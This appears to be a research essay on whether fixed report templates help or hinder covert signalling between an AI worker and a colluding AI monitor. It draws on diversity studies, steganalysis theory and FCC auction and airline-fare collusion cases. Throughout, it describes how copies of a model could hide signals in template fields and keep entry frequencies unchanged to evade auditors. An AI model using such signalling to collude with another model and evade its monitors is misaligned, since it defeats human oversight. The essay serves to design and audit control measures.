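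A shared format could make copies of a model converge more if that model's outputs are unusually varied. In JSON, variety fell from 0.71 to 0.52 for Hermes 4 and from 0.56 to 0.42 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 5, which already had little variety, went from 0.30 to 0.27, and Claude Fable 5 stayed at 0.32. A company would have to test its own model with a template to know how the template affects it.

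Copies of a model may give matching answers less often if they use different formats. Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in chat but always did in JSON, so two copies would match if both used JSON but not if one used JSON and the other chat. Parikh found that JSON significantly changed the answers in 76 of 144 cases where a model kept giving an uncommon answer in chat. If habits depend this much on format, a developer might reduce matching by giving the worker and the monitor different formats. The benefit is uncertain, because the monitor still reads the worker's report and could consider what it would have written in the worker's format.

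### A template around the question

An earlier study did find less variety within single models. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested five models with up to 8 billion parameters on nine tasks, including finishing stories, answering questions and writing news. They gave each model either a bare instruction or the same instruction inside the model's chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. For six tasks, they scored variety by turning each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measuring how far apart the lists for the same prompt were. For the other three, they measured how evenly the answers covered different topics, places or titles.

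The bare instruction produced more variety than the chat template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, for example, Llama 3 scored 0.38 for variety with the bare instruction and 0.19 with the chat template. Replacing the template's markers with the plain words "user" and "assistant" restored only part of the variety. Making the models choose words more randomly also increased variety less when the chat template was present.

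These results don't contradict Parikh's, because the two studies varied different things. Yun and colleagues changed the text around the question and let the models answer in free prose either way. Parikh changed the format of the answer and sent every question through an ordinary chat service, which would normally add a chat template, so any narrowing that chat templates cause was probably present in both of Parikh's conditions. A report template is a format for answers, so Parikh's study is a better guide to its effect.

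But Yun and colleagues' explanation could also apply to report templates. They suggest that models see the same chat template so often in training that it starts to trigger a narrow style of answer. When they trained a small model on instructions without a chat template, its answers were generally more varied. If a company trained a model on thousands of reports in one template, that template might become a trigger too, and copies of the model would then fill it in more uniformly than Parikh's figures suggest.

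Some of the extra variety may consist of worse answers, which aren't useful for signalling. Only acceptable outputs count towards a format's capacity, so losing bad answers doesn't reduce it. In Yun and colleagues' tests, the chat template led to better responses than the bare instruction on a set of 805 general questions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much variety Olmo 3, a family of open models, lost in training, both among all answers and among correct answers alone. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the lost variety was among correct answers, compared with 38% on a programming test.

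Karouzos and colleagues also had the models answer without writing out their reasoning first. This made many answers worse but did not restore their variety, so they attribute the loss to training rather than to the output format. Another study of Olmo models also suggests that training reduces variety. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked a 32-billion-parameter version 96 one-word questions at several stages of its training. The average entropy of its answers to a question, a measure of their unpredictability, fell from 3.19 bits before it was trained to follow instructions to 1.35 bits after the first stage of that training. Part of this drop comes from the model learning to answer questions at all. Even so, copies of a model probably owe most of their shared habits to training, and a template adds to those habits or changes which ones appear.

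### The trade-off between variety and matching

A template can also make copies match more often without affecting their habits, simply by leaving them fewer options. If a model picks option *j* with probability *p*ⱼ, two quantities describe the effect:

entropy = −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ

coincidence rate = Σ *p*ⱼ²

With eight equally likely options, each *p*ⱼ is 1/8. The entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the coincidence rate is 8 × (1/8)² = 12.5%.

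Now suppose the model picks one option 64% of the time, the share that "serendipity" had in JSON, and the other seven share the remaining 36% equally, at about 5.1% each. Then

entropy = 0.64 × 0.644 + 0.36 × 4.28 ≈ 1.95 bits

coincidence rate = 0.64² + 7 × 0.0514² ≈ 43%.

The model's choices have become less varied, and its copies match more than three times as often.

This change in habit does not reduce the capacity as defined earlier. All eight options are still acceptable, so a model could still send 3 bits per report by deliberately using them equally often, but this would depart from its usual pattern. A sender that keeps to its usual frequencies can send at most 1.95 bits per report on average. A rule that removes options reduces the capacity itself, even for a sender willing to risk departing from its usual pattern.

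| Options left by the template | Capacity | Entropy | Coincidence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, equally likely | 3 bits | 3 bits | 12.5% |
| 8, one chosen 64% of the time | 3 bits | 1.95 bits | 43% |
| 3, equally likely | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 33% |
| 2, equally likely | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

Entropy sets a minimum for the coincidence rate. The coincidence rate is the average probability of the option that the model picks, and the entropy is the average of −log₂ of that probability. Since the average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average,

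coincidence rate ≥ 2^(−entropy).

At 3 bits of entropy, copies match at least 12.5% of the time, at 1 bit they match at least half the time, and at zero they always match. Critics of templates are therefore right that removing variety tends to make copies agree, and no design can avoid this entirely.

But the minimum leaves a designer some freedom. Three equally likely options have less capacity and less entropy than the eight unevenly used ones, and produce fewer matches (33% instead of 43%). A template with a few options that the model uses about equally often can therefore reduce both capacity and matches compared with one that has many options and a strong favourite. Designers can't rely on the number of options alone, because the favourite depends on the model.

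### Matching answers and sending signals

Copies that always match, like the workers that nearly always gave a severity score of 3, may still tell each other nothing. A signal requires the worker's choice to depend on what it wants the monitor to know. Suppose two entries for the "untested cases" field in the refund report would be equally fair, "currencies without cents" and "refunds of zero". Let *S* be the secret, in this case whether the flaw is deliberate, and let *Z* be the entry. The information that the entry gives about the secret is

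*I*(*S*; *Z*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *S*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the entropy of the entry and *H*(*Z* | *S*) is the entropy that remains once we know the secret. A fixed habit makes both terms zero. If the worker picks between the entries at random, both are 1 bit, and the difference is zero again.

Suppose instead that half of the flaws are deliberate, and that the worker enters "refunds of zero" for those and "currencies without cents" for honest mistakes. Then *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit and *H*(*Z* | *S*) is zero, so the entry carries a full bit, yet two reports picked at random match only half the time. Colluding workers need their entries to match exactly when they have the same thing to convey. Parikh's and Ballestero and colleagues' experiments gave the models nothing secret to convey, so they can't show whether models do this. A high coincidence rate in such a test could even mean that the models'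 answers hardly vary, which leaves little room for a signal unless the models depart from their usual answers.

Habits could still help two copies settle on a code, because when models don't give their usual answer, they also tend to give the same alternative. In Parikh's later census of 105 models, mustard made up 91% of the condiments named other than ketchup. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian. Models from the same family also shared particular rare answers more often than their overall rate of rare answers would predict. Copies might therefore choose the same rare option as a signal, but the monitor would still have to recognise it as one.

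Matching choices matter most directly when copies of a model collude by acting on a shared cue. A format that made their judgements more alike could increase this kind of collusion, but Parikh's questions about trees and colours are weak evidence that it would. Parikh argues that narrowing the range of answers matters where many are acceptable, as in recommendations or judgements, and does no harm where only one is correct. An obvious flaw has one correct verdict, but a habit that the format strengthened might decide the verdict on a borderline flaw. The monitor could then miss the same flaws as the worker without any collusion, which would also weaken the check.

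*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether separate copies of a model would break a rule against sharing answers. Shared defaults made this possible, but models differed more in how often they chose to share than in how often their choices matched, and groups mixing two models colluded less. A company may therefore gain some protection by using an unrelated model as its monitor. JSON could erode part of that protection because it mainly makes different models' choices more alike. Copies of the same model already agreed so often that JSON had less room to increase their agreement.

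## Whether a fixed format makes hidden signals easier to notice

A template that leaves some room for hidden signals could still help if it made them easier to notice. An odd entry stands out among reports with identical fields, but an odd phrase is harder to spot in free prose, where every report is worded differently. Models that expect someone to notice a signal also have a reason not to send it.

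To notice a signal, someone has to compare what a model wrote with what an honest model would have written. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats this as a statistical test. An observer who knows how often an innocent sender produces each possible message has to decide whether a given sender is innocent, and can err by accusing an innocent sender or missing a guilty one. If guilty senders produce each message as often as innocent ones do, the observer can only guess. Otherwise, the chance of missing a guilty sender shrinks exponentially with the number of independent messages.

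In the refund example, the monitor may be colluding, so the company needs another observer. Suppose it adds an auditor, a model unrelated to the other two, that reads all the reports and looks for signs of signalling.

### The missing baseline

An auditor reading free prose has no baseline to compare it with. Anwar and colleagues explain that learning how honest models write would require a collection of texts known to contain no hidden signals, and nobody can assemble one without already being able to recognise the signals. Texts from another model are a poor substitute because normal reasoning varies substantially between models and training methods.

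Researchers often look for hidden signals by asking a model whether a text seems suspicious or illegible. Anwar and colleagues argue that this check can miss signals that look entirely normal and can flag strange wording that is a harmless by-product of training. They quote a passage of odd reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model and say it is unclear whether the passage contains a hidden signal or is such a by-product.

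A baseline is more stable when something other than the sender determines it. Computers on the internet exchange data in packets, each starting with a header whose fields have a fixed order and length. In 2005, Murdoch and Lewis showed in *Embedding Covert Channels into TCP/IP* that most existing methods of hiding data in these fields were easy to detect, although many people had believed that the random-looking fields made it easy to hide data. One field, for instance, is zero under the default settings of almost every operating system, so any other value is conspicuous. Even the random-looking fields had a structure that the hidden data lacked. But Murdoch and Lewis also showed that a sender escapes detection by reproducing the values found in ordinary packets closely enough.

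### How much of a baseline a template supplies

By analogy, a report template should supply part of the missing baseline, though neither Anwar and colleagues nor Murdoch and Lewis tested templates for AI reports. A template turns each report into a few entries that a program can count. From 1,000 past reports, the auditor could estimate the frequency of an entry that appears 1% of the time to within about 0.3 percentage points. The auditor could not do this for free prose, because most sentences occur only once.

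A template also gives the auditor fewer things to check. Suppose the auditor tracks 20 frequencies, and each has a 1% chance of looking unusual in an honest batch of reports. If they vary independently, at least one will look unusual in 18% of honest batches. With 1,000 features of free prose, at least one would look unusual in nearly every honest batch, so the auditor would have to ignore all but the most extreme deviations.

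However, a template only lists what a worker may enter, and the auditor also needs to know how often an honest worker makes each entry. Murdoch and Lewis could read the published code that generates the header fields, but no such code exists for a model's choices. The company would have to count entries in past reports, and if the worker had been signalling all along, those counts would include its signals. Reports on changes that engineers had checked thoroughly would be safer to count. The company would also need separate counts for different kinds of work, because a change to payment code probably leaves more cases untested than a spelling correction does.

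### A field left blank in 1% of honest reports

Suppose the template lets the worker leave "untested cases" blank if it has tested everything, and honest workers leave it blank in 1% of reports. A colluding worker leaves the field blank to tell the monitor that a flaw is deliberate. As before, 10 of 1,000 flawed changes are deliberate and 990 are honest mistakes. About 10 of the honest reports and all 10 of the colluding ones leave the field blank, so about half of the blanks mark a deliberate flaw.

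A blank field is a fairly good signal for the monitor, because few honest reports contain one by chance. But it also helps the auditor, which finds about 20 blanks where an honest batch would have about 10. An honest batch would contain that many only about 1 time in 300. If the auditor raised an alarm at 19 or more blanks, it would do so in fewer than 1% of honest batches and would catch this batch about two times in three. An engineer could then study the 20 changes with blank fields, which are 2% of the total and include all 10 deliberate flaws.

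The blank stands out to both the monitor and the auditor because honest workers rarely leave one. This partly answers the worry about focal points, since a template that gives two copies an obvious place for a signal also shows the auditor where to look.

The auditor may still need stronger evidence than the monitor does. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) found that agents could recognise partners from clues in ordinary discussion, and these clues may be too weak to justify intervening. A 50% chance that a flaw is deliberate might be enough for a monitor with little to lose. It would not justify withdrawing the worker, but it would justify having an engineer read 20 changes, so a company should investigate odd entries more closely.

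Reports that break the template are easier to spot, though leaving a field blank is allowed and doesn't count as a breach. These breaches are weak evidence of signalling because honest models break templates too. In Verma's tests, even the most reliable model did so in 3.5% of its outputs. At that rate, 1,000 honest reports would contain 35 breaches, and 10 deliberate ones would be hard to notice among them. Enforcing the format helps because it removes both honest and deliberate breaches.

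### More signals, more drift

The more a sender signals, the more its reports differ from honest ones. If the worker marked 50 flaws in 1,000 reports instead of 10, the first 100 reports would contain about 6 blanks instead of 2. An honest worker would leave about 1 blank in those 100 reports, and the chance of it leaving 6 or more is less than 1 in 1,000, so the auditor would have reason to suspect signaling before seeing the rest of the batch.

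Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, uses this relation to set a limit on detection. Let *P*(*x*) be how often honest agents produce the output *x*, and *Q*(*x*) how often colluding agents do. The relative entropy

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

is zero if the two sets of frequencies are the same and grows as they diverge. Any test that sees only the agents' behaviour then satisfies

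detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(*D*/2).

If *D* is 0.005, for example, no test can have a detection rate more than 5 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. Sending more hidden information generally increases *D*, so a sender has to balance how much it conveys against the risk of discovery.

Ghanem also designed a detector for tool-using agents from different companies. It would combine several clues, including whether agents' outputs depend on outcomes they should know nothing about and whether their timing or tool use is unusual. Ghanem has not run the experiments, and the detection rates in the paper are placeholders that show what results might look like. The paper therefore offers a theoretical limit but no evidence about how well the detector works. Ghanem expects tools to leave less room for hidden signals if they accept only structured input and convert it to a canonical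 form.

The trade-off gets worse for the sender over time. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker studied someone who hides data across many photographs. One photograph rarely gives enough evidence for a confident accusation, but Ker found that combining the evidence from many can reveal even very small amounts of hidden data. The amount the sender can hide safely grows only with the square root of the number of photographs.

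The amount of hidden information a template can carry grows in proportion to the number of reports, but the amount a worker can send unnoticed grows much more slowly. If 1% of honest reports leave a field blank, a batch of 1,000 contains 10 blanks on average, typically varying by about 3, and a batch of 100,000 contains 1,000 on average, typically varying by about 31. A worker with 100 times as many reports can therefore hide only about 10 times as many extra blanks in the normal variation.

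### Choices that honest models make equally often

The main objection is that a sender can signal with a common entry. Suppose "refunds of zero" and "currencies without cents" are equally fair entries for the untested cases, and honest workers choose each half the time. If a worker enters "refunds of zero" to mark a deliberate flaw, no one can detect the signal from that report alone.

Counting across many reports reveals the signal only slowly. If 10 of 1,000 reports contained deliberate flaws, "refunds of zero" would appear about 505 times instead of 500, but that count typically varies by about 16. The total relative entropy is about 0.05, so by Ghanem's limit, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate could catch this worker at most 17% of the time. A simple count would catch it only about 2% of the time. The auditor would need about 90,000 reports for the excess to reach three times the typical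 variation, compared with about 900 for the blank field.

The colluding monitor has trouble with this signal too, because half of the honest reports match it by chance. It would not have this trouble if every worker were a colluding copy that avoided "refunds of zero" when its work was honest, because the entry would then appear in only 1% of reports. An auditor would immediately notice the drop from half to 1% if it had a baseline from elsewhere, but it would take 1% to be normal if it knew only these workers' reports.

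A sender that kept every frequency unchanged would leave no statistical trace in the entries, however many the auditor counted. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) confirms that the square-root limit doesn't apply to such a sender, but argues that nobody is likely to manage this with photographs, because nobody knows exactly how innocent photographs are distributed. A few template fields are far simpler than a photograph, so a template makes honest frequencies easier for both the auditor and the worker to learn.

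The auditor then has to compare the entries with something outside the reports, such as what engineers later discover about the code. If the engineers find ten deliberate flaws and all ten reports have the same entry, the match is unlikely to be chance, because ten honest reports would all agree only 1 time in 512. A template makes this comparison easy, but the comparison is only possible after someone has found the flaws by other means.

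### Comparing readers instead of reports

Anwar and colleagues propose a test that needs no baseline of innocent messages. A hidden signal is useful only to a reader who can decode it, so they compare how much a message helps two readers. The Receiver is the model that may know the code, and the Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt the same task with and without the message. For each reader, let *I* be the score with the message minus the score without it. Then

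steganographic gap = *I*(Receiver) − *I*(Sentinel).

Dividing the gap by *I*(Receiver) gives the share of the message's usefulness that only the Receiver can exploit.

In the refund example, the task could be to judge whether a flaw is deliberate. Suppose the monitor and an unrelated model are each right 50% of the time from the code alone. With the worker's report, the monitor is right 90% of the time and the unrelated model 60%. The monitor gains 40 points and the unrelated model gains 10, so the gap is 30 points, or three quarters of the monitor's gain.

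The researchers tested this on models they had trained to track coin flips using code words. For the model with the largest set of code words, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel could decode none of them, 0.29 when it could decode half, and about zero when the Sentinel was the same model. A copy of the worker would make a poor Sentinel because it might share the code. An unrelated model is safer, but a gap may then reflect a difference in ability rather than a hidden code. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several Sentinels to determine which is responsible.

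Some codes produce no gap because any capable model can read them. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications in a positive tone for one group of applicants and a negative tone for another. The trained model and an untrained one both predicted the loan decision from the summaries with about 88% accuracy. Signals placed at a template's most obvious focal points might also produce no gap. The test would then miss them, but an unrelated auditor could read them directly if it looked for them.

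This test answers part of the objection about ordinary-looking choices because it measures how useful the hidden information is, not how much of it there is or how rare the entries are. One bit that marks a flaw as deliberate could produce a large gap. But the auditor has to choose a task that the hidden information helps with, and the information has to affect the Receiver's answers during the test. A Receiver that recognised the test could also do badly on purpose.

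A template would also allow a more direct check. The auditor could change one meaningless choice in a report, leave the code alone, and see whether the monitor's verdict changed. With five fields and short lists of values, the auditor could try most of the possible changes, whereas free prose allows far too many to try.

### Evidence from simulated committees

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, measured how well monitors detect collusion in free prose. They simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options. Some agents had secret instructions to push the option the evidence didn't support. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. The best monitor based on the agents' public positions caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

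A template could require every agent to state its current preference in each round instead of staying silent, and someone could then check those statements against the vote. Colluders could still state a false preference until the last round, but the record would show several agents suddenly switching. Mohsin and Rahman did not test this.

Their other results show that a detector can easily rely on the wrong comparison. They told some agents to collude but added a note saying that the agent had decided to refuse. A detector that looks for unusual activity inside the models flagged 88% of the colluders but also 85% of these refusers, so it was mostly detecting the instruction. An auditor of templated reports could make a similar mistake by comparing suspect reports with honest ones from easier tasks, because the auditor would then be detecting task difficulty. Mohsin and Rahman also found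 that a promised false-alarm rate no longer held after they reworded the prompts, so a company should collect a new baseline whenever it revises its template or updates its model.

### Reviewers who compare and reviewers who tick boxes

None of these experiments measured how templates affect the people and models who read the reports, so this part is reasoning. An engineer with 50 reports in one template can put them in a table, sort it by any field and see which ones differ. With 50 reports in free prose, the engineer would have to read each one and remember the others. A model reviewer should benefit too, because it has less to interpret when every report has the same fields.

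But a fixed format can also make reviewers less careful. An engineer may check only that a report's five fields are filled in and never open the code. Many users of Claude Code already pay little attention to the requests they approve, and uniform reports could encourage the same habit. A model reviewer could learn the same habit in training if complete reports usually deserved approval. This would help a colluding worker, since its report would be as complete as any other.

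Prose also contains clues that a template removes. An engineer who reads the worker's explanation of the rounding mistake might notice that it doesn't fit the change, but the refund template has no field for that explanation.

A company can limit these drawbacks by having a program do the counting and flag unusual reports. An engineer would then study the code behind those reports, along with a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because the program will never flag a worker that signals only through ordinary entries.

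## What happened when auctions and airlines changed their formats

In the 1990s, US authorities tightened the standardized formats for bids in radio licence auctions and for airline fares because they believed firms were using them to collude. Economists later studied both markets, so there is some evidence of how colluders respond when a format stops allowing unnecessary choices.

### Bids that named a market

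The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sells licences to use radio frequencies. Between August 1996 and January 1997 it auctioned 1,479 of them, three in each of 493 local markets. Companies could bid on any licence in each round, and the auction ended when a round passed without a new bid. After every round, the FCC published each bid and the bidder's name. Bidders typed in their own amounts, in whole dollars.

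*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how some bidders used the last three digits of their bids to name a market. Many bids ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so those digits hardly affected the price. USWest and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378 on the FCC's list. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where it had not bid since McLeod took the lead in round 24. McLeod now had to pay more to get Waterloo back, and the last three digits showed that it was being punished for bidding on Rochester. When McLeod bid on Rochester again, USWest bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another market where McLeod was ahead, and McLeod then gave up Rochester.

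Three free digits can carry about 10 bits, enough to identify one of 493 markets, which takes about 9. The digits added only 0.1% to USWest's bid for Waterloo. The two companies didn't need to agree on a code beforehand, because the FCC's list gave every bidder the same labels for the markets.

Bidders could also warn a rival without using the digits. NorthCoast and NextWave were competing for Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast bid $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had been ahead for over a hundred rounds. (NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011, as a kind of signature.) NextWave took Harrisburg back at a higher price and stopped bidding on Canton.

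Cramton and Schwartz searched the auction's 23,157 bids with a program and then checked the suspicious ones by hand. They found 37 bouts of retaliation. Bidders won the licence they wanted in 12 of the 23 bouts with coded digits and in 7 of the 14 without. The digits made little difference to the success rate, though the numbers are small and the selection was partly subjective. For example, they left out some uncoded warnings that worked immediately, because these could have been coincidences. All their evidence of signalling is circumstantial.

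Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly. They paid $2.52 per inhabitant of the area covered for licences in the two groups open to companies of any size, while the other bidders paid $4.34. Part of that gap came from Sprint, which didn't signal and paid unusually high prices. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz put the prices at $3.06 for the signallers and $4.41 for the others. In the third group, which the FCC had reserved for smaller companies, competition was stronger and both kinds of bidder paid about $1.66 before adjustment.

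These lower prices don't prove that signalling worked. Bidders who won licences after a successful warning paid close to what the researchers' model predicted, and the estimated loss was only $12–18 million in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. But bidders tend to send warnings where competition is already driving up the price, and the threat of retaliation may have kept prices down elsewhere. Cramton and Schwartz therefore think the indirect losses could have been large.

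### Choosing from listed amounts

The FCC responded by making bidders in later auctions choose from a list of amounts, so they could no longer choose the digits themselves. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) compares four large auctions, one with typed bids and three with listed amounts. Two of the three offered nine amounts for each licence, starting at the minimum acceptable bid and rising in steps of about 10%. A choice among nine amounts can still carry up to 3.2 bits, but it costs the bidder more, because each step up the list adds far more to the price than three digits did. The last auction offered only one amount for most licences.

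| Auction | How bidders set the amount | Bids above the minimum | Bids more than 5% above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1995–96 | typed | 48.7% | 4.3% |
| Auction 35, 2000–01 | nine listed amounts | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| AWS-1, 2006 | nine listed amounts | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 700 MHz, 2008 | usually one listed amount | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Much of the drop from 48.7% to about 1% was automatic, because bidders could no longer add a few dollars to the minimum. The last column is more informative for the middle two auctions, where bidders could still make large jumps but did so about a quarter as often as before. Bajari and Yeo warn that the new format may not have caused the decline, because the first auction had many small bidders and no minimum opening prices, and the industry changed a great deal over the following decade.

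The new format didn't stop retaliation. In the 2006 auction, T-Mobile had held the high bid for Hawaii since round 55, until Cavalier Wireless outbid it. T-Mobile took Hawaii back in round 117 and, in the same round, outbid Cavalier for Columbia, Missouri, its only bid on Columbia in the auction. Cavalier retook Columbia in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again.

T-Mobile sent its warning by choosing which licence to bid on, and limiting bids to a list of amounts can't remove that choice. The choice determines what a bidder buys, not just how it writes its bid, so the FCC could have removed it only by deciding for the bidders what to buy. The 2006 auction offered 1,122 licences, so the choice among them could in principle carry about 10 bits, as much as the three digits had, although a bid works as a warning only on a licence that the rival wants. Unlike a warning in the digits, this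 kind carries a risk, because the sender may have to buy a licence it has no use for if the rival doesn't respond.

In 2008, the FCC also stopped publishing bidders' names during the auction. By their strictest definition, Bajari and Yeo counted 38 bouts of retaliation in 2006 and 17 in 2008. Companies placed more than twice as many bids in 2008, so the rate fell from about 23 per 10,000 bids to about 5. Some of the 17 were probably coincidences, because bidders couldn't see whom they were outbidding. Some of the 38 probably were too. Both auctions used listed amounts, so this comparison offers some evidence about the effect of hiding names but none about the effect of removing digits. Nobody has counted retaliation by the same definition before and after the FCC introduced the lists.

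### Fare filings as a language

The airlines' format held more information than an auction bid. In the early 1990s, almost every US airline sent its fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which the large airlines owned. ATP sent them on to the airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. Each fare had a code, an amount, rules, a permitted route and up to two footnotes. A footnote could contain a first ticket date (when the fare would go on sale), a last ticket date (when it would be withdrawn) or limits on when the passenger could travel. Each footnote had a short label, such as "A" or "32".

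In December 1992, the US government sued ATP and eight airlines. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), the airlines used these fields to negotiate. An airline proposed higher fares by filing them with a first ticket date weeks ahead. Rivals filed the same fares and date if they agreed, or a counterproposal if they didn't. If the date approached without agreement, the airlines postponed it. A Continental employee wrote that increases could be "delayed again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers. The airlines lost no sales while they negotiated, because customers could not yet buy tickets at the proposed fares.

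Airlines could use the footnote labels to link fares on different routes. In April 1989, American offered discounts on a few daily flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta responded by discounting all of its flights there. American matched Delta's discounts but gave them a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed a version that would start later and cover only two flights. Then it filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same footnote label and the same last ticket date. A Delta employee called this an "obvious retaliation". Delta limited its discounts to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. For many travellers, the price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138.

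The department said it had identified more than fifty such agreements, affecting hundreds of routes. An economist estimated that under one agreement, which affected 400 routes, passengers on just 29 of them overpaid by at least $11 million. The airlines settled, so no court tested these claims. American denied having broken the law.

All colluders need others to recognize a punishment as a punishment, and shared labels helped with this. When an airline cuts a fare to punish a rival, other airlines may think it is breaking an agreement and retaliate by mistake. A matching footnote label let them tell the difference, much as the digits 378 did for McLeod.

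The format was also much easier for the airlines to read than for the public. The airlines ran programs that sorted each day's filings and searched for links between routes. Travel agents saw one route at a time, and their screens didn't show the footnote labels. The ticket dates were visible, but they were wrong 54% of the time, and in 28% of cases a fare was still on sale fifteen days or more after its supposed last date. The department took this as evidence that the dates were meant for rivals rather than customers.

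### What the decree restricted

United and USAir agreed to a settlement when the government filed the suit, and the other airlines and ATP accepted similar terms in 1994. The resulting court order, or decree, was to last ten years. It left the filing system in place and restricted particular fields:

| Field | Use that concerned the department | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket date | proposing an increase | banned |
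| Last ticket date | proposing to end a discount | allowed only for advertised sales or to match another airline's fare |
| Footnote label | linking fares on different routes | no two labels for the same content, and no labels for empty footnotes |
| Fare code | addressing a particular rival | may show only the type of fare and its conditions |
| Processing tag | replacing footnote labels as a link | hidden from other airlines |

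The rule for footnote labels imposes a canonical form, meaning that the same content always gets the same label. If an airline had 32 interchangeable labels for the same pair of dates, its choice among them could carry 5 bits of hidden information. Allowing only one label removes that channel, and customers lose nothing. Banning first ticket dates went further, because it removed information that customers could in theory have used. The department justified the ban on the grounds that the dates were often wrong.

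The decree also barred ATP from showing fare changes to the airlines before it sent them to the reservation systems, or more often than those systems updated.

The decree didn't restrict the fares themselves. American's lawyer sent the department a list of practices and asked which ones would be illegal. In one, an airline raises its fares on Friday and withdraws the increase on Sunday if its rivals haven't matched it. In another, an airline answers a rival's $101 fare on one of its important routes with a $101 fare on a route that matters to the rival, and withdraws it when the rival backs down. The department replied that the decree allowed both, even if they became a regular pattern. Airlines could therefore still send messages through their choice of fares, as bidders could through their choice of licences in the auctions. But customers could buy these fares, so an airline now risked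 losing sales or money while it waited for its rivals to respond.

The department treated free prose more leniently than fixed fields. Airlines could still announce that they expected fares to rise, as long as they named no dates, amounts or routes, because the department thought such statements were too general to help airlines coordinate. This distinction supports the critics' view that precise common fields make agreement easier, but lawyers and economists drew it from judgement rather than measurement. The leniency also applied only to vague prose, since a press release that gave exact fares and dates would have broken the decree.

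### Fares after the settlement

The restrictions seem to have had little lasting effect. *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (Miller 2010) compared parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. Prices fell in response to the investigation but rose again after the settlement, while the number of tickets sold in the affected markets declined. Miller concludes that the case reduced collusion temporarily at best.

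The timing suggests that the initial fall in fares had more to do with scrutiny than with the format. American gave up advance notice of fare changes in February 1993, while it was still fighting the suit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *American to Comply With Restrictions* (1993). Several other airlines had already done so. If removing the dates had been enough to prevent coordination, fares should have stayed low after the settlement, when the same restrictions were legally binding. Miller also found that the importance of contact between airlines on many routes fell and then recovered. This fits a return to retaliation across routes, which the decree allowed.

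The Department of Justice later accused at least one airline of using a field that the decree had left open. Airlines could still file travel dates, which tell customers when they can fly, although the department had warned in 1994 against using them to coordinate fares. According to Fox News, the department alleged that American had published stricter advance-purchase requirements for future travel dates only, which reduced its risk of losing current sales. American agreed to pay $3 million, and the department's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004) describes a new limit on its use of travel dates. In a statement carried in Breaking Travel News' *American Settles Consent Decree Dispute*, American called this a technical dispute and admitted no wrongdoing.

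Similar accusations returned after the decree expired. Air Freight News' *JetBlue-Spirit trial revives DOJ claim over air-fare collusion* describes "flashing", in which an airline adds a fare to the shared database and quickly cancels it to get a rival's attention. The government presented examples from 2020, but a JetBlue manager denied that his team had meant to send a signal. Limits on what each field may contain would not prevent flashing, because it relies on changing an entry. Modi (2026) argues that airlines' pricing algorithms may now help them collude by exchanging fare data that isn't public. Rules about published fields would not cover that exchange either.

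### Standardization as evidence of collusion

Antitrust law sometimes treats standardization itself as suspicious. In C-O-Two Fire Equipment v. United States (1952), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that makers of fire extinguishers had conspired to fix prices. It relied partly on the firms' artificial standardization of their products, along with identical bids and price increases during a surplus. Standardization makes price fixing easier because firms with different products also have to agree on how much each difference is worth. It usually has honest purposes, such as making parts interchangeable, so it is suspicious mainly when customers gain nothing from it. This reasoning doesn't apply directly to a report template, because the developer imposes it on the models. Matching reports are also weak evidence of collusion between copies of a model, which tend to give the same answers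 anyway. But a developer can still check whether readers need each field.

### How far the comparison holds

Both cases support the claim that unneeded choices in a format tend to be used for signaling. Bidders used digits that didn't matter to the price, and the airlines allegedly used labels that customers never saw. Both cases also support the critics' claim that common terms make agreement easier, since market numbers and ticket dates meant the same thing to every firm. A report template with an unnecessary reference number or a choice of equivalent codes would give models the same opportunities to signal each other.

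The bids and fares had fixed fields both before and after the changes, so these cases compare loose templates with tight ones, not standardized formats with free prose. They suggest that tightening a template removes the easiest and most precise signals, and that determined colluders then signal through their substantive choices. They don't show that collusion would have been harder if the bidders and airlines had written to each other in ordinary sentences.

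The fixed fields did help outsiders investigate. Cramton and Schwartz could search 23,157 bids with a program because every bid consisted of a bidder, a licence, a round and an amount. But they searched after the licences had already been sold. A company that wants to stop a flawed change to its billing code would have to search while the reports are coming in.

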